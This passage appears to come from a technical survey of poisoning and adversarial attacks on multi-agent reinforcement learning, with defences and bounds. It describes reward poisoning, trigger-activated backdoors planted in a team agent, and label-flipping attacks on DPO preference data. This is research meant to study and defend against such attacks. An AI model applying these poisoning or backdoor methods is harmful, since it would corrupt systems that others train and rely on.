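| Joint actions covered | What the attacker may falsify | Error from corruption |
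|---|---|---|
| **All, after the attack** | Anything | $H^2 d\,\epsilon$ |
| **The equilibrium and every deviation by one player, after the attack** | Rewards and next states | $H^2 d\,\epsilon$ |
| **The same, but only before the attack** | Anything | $H^2 d^{3/2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$ |

Data that covers only the equilibrium isn't enough, even if it is uncorrupted, because the learner has to know what each player would get by deviating. The middle row applies to reward poisoning, which doesn't change the recorded states or actions. In the last row, the attacker can also destroy the coverage, and the error scales with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ instead of $\epsilon$. With 1% corruption, $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is ten times as large as $\epsilon$. Under a mild extra condition on the features, the error is again proportional to $\epsilon$, but with a factor of $d^3$.

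The learner also needs to know how much corruption to expect. If the data cover only the equilibrium and single-player deviations from it, any algorithm that succeeds on clean data without knowing the corruption level $\epsilon$ will have an error of at least 1/2 on some corrupted dataset, with probability at least 1/4.

These guarantees apply to the attack that installs a Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only if the attacker edits few enough records. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, no robust average could have helped, because each joint action had only one record.

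### Team members under an attacker's control

Clean data don't protect a team from a member that misbehaves. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team in which an attacker controls some members that appear to work normally. A central planner announces a joint action, and the compromised members may then replace their own parts of it. The planner sees the reward and the next state, but doesn't know who is compromised or what they did. This is an action attack that can override only certain agents.

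The planner wants the policy with the highest guaranteed reward. Sun and Wang prove that if the attacker sees the plan first, the planner doesn't need to randomise, as in McMahan and colleagues' recursion. Randomising can help if the attacker must choose before seeing the plan. Suppose a team of two earns 1 if its members' actions match, and the attacker controls one of them. An attacker that sees the plan can always cause a mismatch. If it can't see the plan, the honest member can choose at random and the team earns 0.5 on average.

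Learning a secure policy from experience may be impossible if the compromised member behaves well during learning. Suppose the honest member chooses between two tasks, and the compromised member could sabotage exactly one of them. If it sabotages neither, both tasks give a reward of 1 and the planner can't tell which is safe. Sun and Wang prove that any algorithm has an expected shortfall in guaranteed reward of at least $K/2$ over $K$ episodes in one of the two possible games, even though the team earns the full reward throughout.

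They therefore split the shortfall into two parts. One is the difference between the best guaranteed reward and what the team actually earned. The other, $D_K$, is the difference between what the team earned and what it would have earned under the worst possible sabotage of its policies. Their algorithm keeps the expected total to at most the order of

$$H^2 S\sqrt{AK} + \mathbb{E}[D_K],$$

ignoring logarithms, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. If the attacker always does its worst, $D_K$ is zero and the team learns to defend itself.

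The full bound has such a large constant that, for two agents with two actions each, one state and one step, it becomes informative only after about five million episodes. The algorithm also relies on a planning routine for which Sun and Wang give no polynomial-time method. The defence assumes that the rewards the planner receives are true and that all honest members share them, so it doesn't cover reward poisoning.

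### Planning for an uncertain game

Robust Markov games guard against errors in the model of the game, whether or not an attacker caused them. Each player considers a set of possible games and chooses its best reply to the other players, assuming the worst game in the set. At a robust Nash equilibrium, no player can improve its worst case by deviating alone.

McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, show that finding such an equilibrium is equivalent to solving an ordinary game with an added penalty on the players' policies. The form of the penalty depends on the set of possible games. If every payoff may be wrong by up to 0.5, each player subtracts 0.5 from everything and the equilibrium stays the same. If the errors have a limited total size, they do the most harm to players who always choose the same action. For instance, if the squares of the errors in a player's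 payoff table $R_i$ sum to at most $\alpha^2$, its worst-case payoff in a two-player game is

$$\pi_i^\top R_i\, \pi_{-i} - \alpha\,\|\pi_i\|\,\|\pi_{-i}\|,$$

where $\|\pi_i\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. It equals 1 for a player who never randomises and about 0.71 for one who chooses evenly between two actions.

This hedging offers some protection against the dominance attack. In the poisoned prisoner's dilemma, cooperating appears to earn 0.1 more than defecting, whichever move the other player makes. With $\alpha = 1$, each player cooperates 55% of the time at the robust equilibrium, instead of always. The attacker can still get full cooperation by widening this lead from 0.1 to 1, but that raises the attack cost from 64 to 100.

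McMahan, Artiglio and Xie prove that computing a robust equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for one-shot zero-sum games. Each player guards against a different version of the payoffs, so the game they effectively play is no longer zero-sum. The problem becomes tractable for two-player zero-sum games if the penalty splits into a separate part for each player.

Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, consider general-sum games with many states, where the transition probabilities may differ from those of a reference model. Their algorithm finds a robust coarse correlated equilibrium to within $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $H^9 d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples, where $H$ is the length of the game and $d$ here is the number of features for each agent's own actions. This number doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents, but doubling the length of the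 game multiplies it by 512. The guarantee covers uncertainty only in the transitions, and it assumes that the algorithm learns the reference model from samples that haven't been falsified. If an attacker had falsified them, the algorithm could learn the wrong model, and the equilibrium would then be robust to small departures from that model instead of the true one.

### General-sum learners and the dominance attack

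*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a defence for general-sum learners. Each record in its data contains two sequences of play and, for each agent, a label showing which sequence that agent prefers. The attacker can falsify a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records. The learner estimates every agent's rewards with a method that discards suspicious records, then looks for a joint policy for which the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone is small.

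With $n$ agents and data that cover the whole feature space, this total gain is roughly proportional to $n\epsilon$, plus an error from limited data. If the data cover only an equilibrium and single-agent deviations from it, the gain is proportional to $n\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Both methods search through all joint policies, which is intractable. If a coarse correlated equilibrium is good enough, a third method achieves the $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ rate in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly slower than polynomial. The first bound also has a factor that grows like $e^H$, about 22,000 for ten steps, which the summary of the results omits.

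These guarantees don't directly cover the dominance attack, which changes recorded rewards instead of preferences. They also assume a limit on the number of records the attacker falsifies, while the dominance attack minimises the total change to the rewards. In the running example, the attacker can spread its total change of 64 over 30 of the 40 records, or concentrate it in 7 by raising some rewards to the cap of 10. The concentrated version would fail against a learner that used medians instead of averages, because most records of each joint action would be unaltered. But the attacker could then edit six of the ten records for each of three joint actions, raising each reward it needs to by 2.1 or 1.1. This would falsify 18 records instead of 7, but change the rewards by a total of only 38.4 instead of 64.

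Sun and Wang mention a defence for general-sum games, *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* (2024), but it protects against agents that an attacker takes over after training. Yao and colleagues studied slower learning rates, which protect agents that learn online in strongly monotone games, but not agents that learn from stored records. None of the defences described here has a guarantee for general-sum learners whose recorded rewards an attacker has changed to make a target dominant.

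The reasoning of Banihashem and colleagues suggests one way to build such a defence. In the poisoned prisoner's dilemma, the recorded reward for cooperating is exactly 0.1 higher than for defecting in all four comparisons, which is suspicious. An attacker that minimises its total change never lowers a target action's reward or raises an alternative's. If the data are poisoned, the true reward for defecting is therefore at least as high as recorded, while the true reward for cooperating may be much lower. A player who judges each action by its worst case would defect, as in the original game.

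However, a false alarm can do more harm in a game than it does to a single learner. If nobody had tampered with the records, one player who defected against a cooperator would lose only 0.1, but if both players became suspicious and defected, each would earn 1 instead of 5.1.

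## How far do the results reach beyond small, known games?

Most of the theorems so far apply to games small enough to write out as tables. The attacks on stored records also need data on every joint action that matters to the target, and the optimal attacks in the meta-MDP require full knowledge of the environment and the victims. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions in theory mainly for single learners. For teams of agents that use neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments, most of which disturb teams that have already finished training.

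### A test for a single learner

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives a test of whether an attacker can cheaply impose a particular target policy on a learner in a linear MDP with $d$ features. "Cheaply" means that, against any no-regret learner, the total change to the rewards is sublinear in the number of episodes $T$, and the learner follows the target in all but a sublinear number of episodes. An attacker who knows the environment solves

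$$\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\; \epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} Q^\dagger_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \;\ge\; Q^\dagger_h(s,a) + \epsilon \\[2pt] \langle \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s)),\, \theta^\dagger_h \rangle = \langle \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s)),\, \theta_h \rangle \\[2pt] \|\theta^\dagger_h\| \le \sqrt{d} \end{cases}$$

for every step $h$, every state $s$ that the target policy reaches and every other action $a$. Here $\theta_h$ are the true reward parameters, $\theta^\dagger_h$ are the false ones, and $Q^\dagger$ is the Q function under the false rewards. The top line puts the target action ahead by at least $\epsilon$. The middle line leaves the rewards for target play unchanged, so the attacker pays nothing once the learner has settled on the target. The bottom line limits the size of the false rewards. This is a convex program, which standard software can solve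 when there are finitely many states and actions.

The gap $\epsilon^*$ is the largest advantage the attacker can give the target without changing the rewards for target play. The paper proves that an attack can succeed with little total change to the rewards if and only if this gap is positive. If it is, the attacker reports false rewards only when the learner deviates from the target, as in Liu and Lai's reward attack.

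The gap can be negative. Suppose a machine can process one or two parts at a time, and the learner assumes that the reward is proportional to the number of parts. One part earns 0.4 and two earn 0.8. The attacker wants the machine to process one part at a time. If the reward for one part stays at 0.4, the proportional reward for two must be 0.8, so the gap is $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$.

Reporting that two parts earn nothing would not stop the learner from returning to two parts, because every round with one part is more evidence that parts are valuable. The attacker has to make the estimated value of a part negative. With features of 0.5 for one part and 1 for two, a least-squares estimate is negative only if the sum of feature times reward is negative. Each one-part round adds $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ to this sum, and changing any reward by 1 lowers the sum by at most 1. The attacker therefore has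 to change the rewards by at least 0.2 for every round in which the learner chooses one part, as the attacker wants, or 200,000 over a million rounds.

The general proof for negative gaps uses the same idea. If an attack could succeed with only small total changes to the rewards, the learner would spend almost all its time on target play. Its estimates would then satisfy the program's constraints with a gap of at least zero, which is impossible because the maximum gap is negative. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, which has no special protection against attacks, so the robustness comes from the environment and its features.

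The theorem also classifies a gap of exactly zero as robust, but the published argument for this case covers only false rewards that follow a fixed function. Attacks that fade over time, like the one on rock-paper-scissors, fall outside that argument and can succeed. Suppose the gap is zero because one part and two parts both earn 0. The attacker can lower the reported reward by $0.5\,t^{-0.2}$ per part in round $t$. LSVI-UCB's exploration bonus shrinks faster than this, so the algorithm settles on one part, and the total change to the rewards grows only like $T^{0.8}$.

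An attacker who doesn't know the environment can use a two-stage version of the attack. The attacker first rewards the learner for following the target, then uses the resulting data to design penalties for everything else. Under several further conditions, including a particular type of learner, the total change to the rewards is at most of the order of $d^{3/2}H^{5/2}T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, with ten features ($d$) and ten steps per episode ($H$), this bound falls below the total from changing every reward by the maximum only after about a trillion episodes ($T$).

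### Tests on learned environments

Real control tasks are rarely linear, so the experiments used a deep learning method called CTRL to learn linear versions of three simulated ones. The attacker wanted a running robot to run backwards (HalfCheetah), a car to climb the wrong hill (MountainCar) and a pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright. For each task, the researchers collected 100 learned environments that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust, and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the attacker's total changes levelled off and whether the victim learned the target:

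| Task | Vulnerable: changes levelled off | Vulnerable: victim learned target | Robust: changes did not level off | Robust: victim did not learn target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HalfCheetah** | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| **MountainCar** | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| **Pendulum** | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were good, but in 7% to 12% of the environments classed as robust, the victim learned the target anyway. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different attack might have worked.

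The test could classify the same task as vulnerable in one run and robust in another, because CTRL learns different features each time. The result in the machine example also depends on the features. If the learner's model includes a constant term as well, the attacker can leave the reward for one part at 0.4 and make two parts look worse, and the gap becomes positive. The test therefore classifies a task together with a set of features. The paper concludes that the test predicts attacks on the original environments, but the experiments used the learned versions, and the paper acknowledges elsewhere that there may be no guarantee for the originals.

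The theorem and the experiments cover one learner, and no comparable test for Markov games seems to exist. Nika and colleagues also work with linear Markov games, but their theorems concern a defence. One direction of the single-learner result should carry over: if the attacker can make every agent's target action dominant without changing the rewards for target play, no-regret learners will learn to play those actions. But with ten agents and five actions each, checking this condition takes about 78 million comparisons in every state and step. The converse is harder because an attack can work without making every target action dominant, as happened in the prisoner's dilemma when the attack installed only a Nash equilibrium. A game could therefore fail the dominance test and still be vulnerable. Liu and Lai's impossibility results for bounded attacks cover particular games and don't provide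 a general test.

An attacker can also do without full coverage more easily when there is only one learner. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) assumes only that the learner finds nearly the best policy among those its data cover well. The attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm. It changes rewards in the data so that good policies look bad and bad ones look good, while limiting both the largest change to a reward and the total change. The attack worked in most tests with deep learners on standard datasets. However, its goal was only to make the learner perform badly. Installing a particular equilibrium among several learners also requires data on what each agent would get by deviating from it.

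### Disguises that fool everyone

In *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Liu and colleagues study attackers who change how objects look without changing the objects. For example, an attacker could make a worthless target look valuable so that enemy robots waste resources on it. A disguise gives all victims the same false impression, or closely related ones, whereas an ordinary observation attack can show each victim something different. In the meta-MDP, the feasible sets for joint observations would therefore contain only combinations that a shared disguise could produce.

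The attackers know the victims' policies. The games have only a few positions, and dynamic programming solves them exactly. The experiments don't involve deep learners. The table shows how much of their normal reward the victims kept over five steps when the attack took place after training.

| Game | Victims | Same disguise for everyone | Separate false observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ring of three positions** | 2 | 34.4% | 33.1% |
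| **2×2 board** | 2 | 47.3% | 43.6% |
| **3×3 board** | 3 | 39.0% | 16.7% |

Lu and colleagues' conclusion that disguises do nearly as much damage as separate false observations holds in the two smaller games, but on the 3×3 board the victims kept more than twice as much reward under disguises. The paper's theorem may explain why. It guarantees a small difference between the two attacks only when the false impression that hurts one victim most also does nearly as much harm to the others, which is less likely when more victims are spread over more positions.

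On the 3×3 board, the attackers also had a limited budget for faking their positions. They shared this budget, which refilled at every step, and appearing one cell away from their true position used 1 unit. With 6 units, they did as much damage as attackers with no budget limit.

Disguises can also poison training. If the attacker shows the true state $s'$ as $s$ with probability $x(s' \to s)$, and $p(s')$ is how often $s'$ occurs, the agent learns the reward function

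$$R^{d}(s,a) = \frac{\sum_{s'} x(s' \to s)\, p(s')\, R(s',a)}{\sum_{s'} x(s' \to s)\, p(s')}.$$

Suppose an action earns 10 in one state and 2 in another, and the attacker makes each state look like the other. The agent learns that the action earns 2 in the first state and 10 in the second. The effect resembles reward poisoning, even though the attacker has not changed any reward.

In a test with two agents on the ring, the attacker disguised their positions at one of the seven time steps during training and did nothing afterwards. The agents' expected reward from one starting position fell by 28.5%. If the attacker instead swaps states in the same way at every step, the agents can learn to earn their full reward under the disguise, but they fail when the attacker removes it because their policy fits the swapped states.

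### Poisoning deep teams during training

*BLAST* used altered rewards to plant its backdoor in one member of a team trained with deep reinforcement learning. The paper reports tests on the pursuit game and on StarCraft, a video game in which the team's units fight enemy units. The attacker retrains one agent in a trained team while the others stay frozen. In 2% to 5% of the training episodes, an enemy unit near this agent makes a particular series of moves over four or five steps. For the next 20 or 40 steps, the attacker replaces the agent's reward with one that is higher when its teammates' observations are close to those from past failures, and when the teammates depart from the actions they would otherwise have taken.

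The table gives the share of games the team won on three maps. Each range covers teams trained with three different algorithms.

| Team size | Original team | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, after trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 97–98% | 94–96% | 0–13% |
| **5** | 95–98% | 91–94% | 2–17% |
| **8** | 96–98% | 92–94% | 3–18% |

After the trigger, the agent left the battle but stayed within its teammates' sight. Some teammates moved to bad positions, and the enemy killed the team. Two standard methods for detecting backdoors, which look for unusual patterns inside the network, couldn't separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones.

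The attacker needs a lot of access, because it calculates the false reward by running the teammates' policies and rewinding the simulator to compare what they would do after different actions. The teammates also don't learn during the attack. The experiment therefore shows that altered rewards can turn one agent against a fixed team. It doesn't show that an attacker can steer several deep agents while they all learn.

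Choi, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, study a case closer to that. A team of simulated crawling robots learns to walk, and the attacker places a cube in the arena. Because the robots share a reward, when one touches the cube they all receive a huge reward, which lures the team away from walking. Choi and colleagues also report that small, well-chosen reward changes can worsen a trained team's behaviour without triggering obvious anomaly detectors.

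The mediator also steered two neural-network agents to hunt a stag together by rewarding them for it, but it had first trained on the same kind of agents, which a real attacker may not be able to do.

### Disturbing teams after training

Researchers have tested teams of deep reinforcement learning agents more widely against attacks that begin after training than against attacks during training. These tests can show how fragile a policy is, but they don't measure how much poisoning it takes to make agents learn a new one.

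In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025), the attacker can slightly change what the agents observe but has no access to their policies, actions or rewards. In the Misalign attack, the attacker records observations and trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of the others. It then chooses changes that make these predictions as wrong as possible. This makes the agents disagree with each other, rather than giving the whole team the same false belief as a disguise would. For instance, agents that should attack the same weak enemy may each pick a different one.

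The tests covered 22 tasks in food gathering, warehouse work and StarCraft. Observations from 1,000 time steps could be enough to train the attacker's network. In two StarCraft tasks, the damage came close to that of an attacker with full access to the policies. The budget was the largest change allowed to any number in an observation. The table shows how much longer the agents took in two versions of the food-gathering task, both on an 8×8 grid that they could see in full:

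| Largest change allowed | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary version** | 6% | 76% | 286% |
| **All agents must act together** | 11% | 189% | 227% |

In some other versions, small changes had little effect or even shortened the task. Andam and colleagues argue that delaying the task is a more realistic aim for a weak attacker than making it fail completely, and that a delay still makes the operator use more energy and computing time.

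They also tested an attacker that can't read the observations. It pushes the agents' observations in perpendicular directions, so that the errors are unrelated. This often did more damage than random noise in the food and warehouse tasks, but hardly more in several StarCraft tasks.

Disturbing one agent can be enough to harm a team. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attacker changed the observations of one StarCraft unit in a team of five, which lowered the team's reward and win rate. An attacker may not need to tamper with any agent's signals. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), attacks through an added neutral agent cut the victims' win rate from 95% to 8% on a StarCraft map with eight units, and from 72% to 28% in a driving task at a junction. According to the paper's text, every win rate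 fell from at least 95% to at most 10%, but its table contains exceptions, including the junction task.

### When the rewards come from people

Developers often train language models on human judgments instead of numerical rewards. Each training example contains two responses to a prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model on these comparisons without first estimating a reward function. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies an attacker who tries to make DPO produce a target policy by flipping as few labels as possible.

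As in reward poisoning, the attacker changes the learner's evidence about which behaviour is good, not the learning algorithm. Unlike a reward, which can change by any amount, a label can only be flipped or left as it is, so the attacker has to choose a combination of records to flip. Deciding whether any combination works is NP-hard in general.

For a simple class of policies, called log-linear, flipping label $i$ shifts the gradient of the training loss by

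$$o_i\,\beta\,\big[\psi(s_i,a_i) - \psi(s_i,a_i')\big],$$

where $o_i$ is the original label (1 or $-1$), $\psi$ gives the features of a prompt and response, and $\beta$ is a training setting. This shift is the same whatever the model's current parameters. Training ends where the gradient is zero, so the attacker looks for flips whose shifts cancel the original gradient $g^\dagger$ at the target policy. Features have length at most 1, so no flip can shift the gradient by more than $2\beta$, and the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. With a gradient of length 30 and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 150. In a neural network, the shift depends on the current parameters, so this calculation no longer applies directly.

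There is only one learner in this attack, whereas the defence by Nika and colleagues covers preference data from several agents.

### How an attacker could get access

The experiments described here ran in simulators or on stored data, not on deployed systems. The papers do suggest ways a real attacker could gain access. A company may outsource training to a contractor who plants a backdoor, or a participant in a shared system may contribute a compromised agent, as *BLAST* proposes. Xu and colleagues point to dishonest suppliers of training data, and *When Can You Poison Rewards?* points to untrusted simulators.
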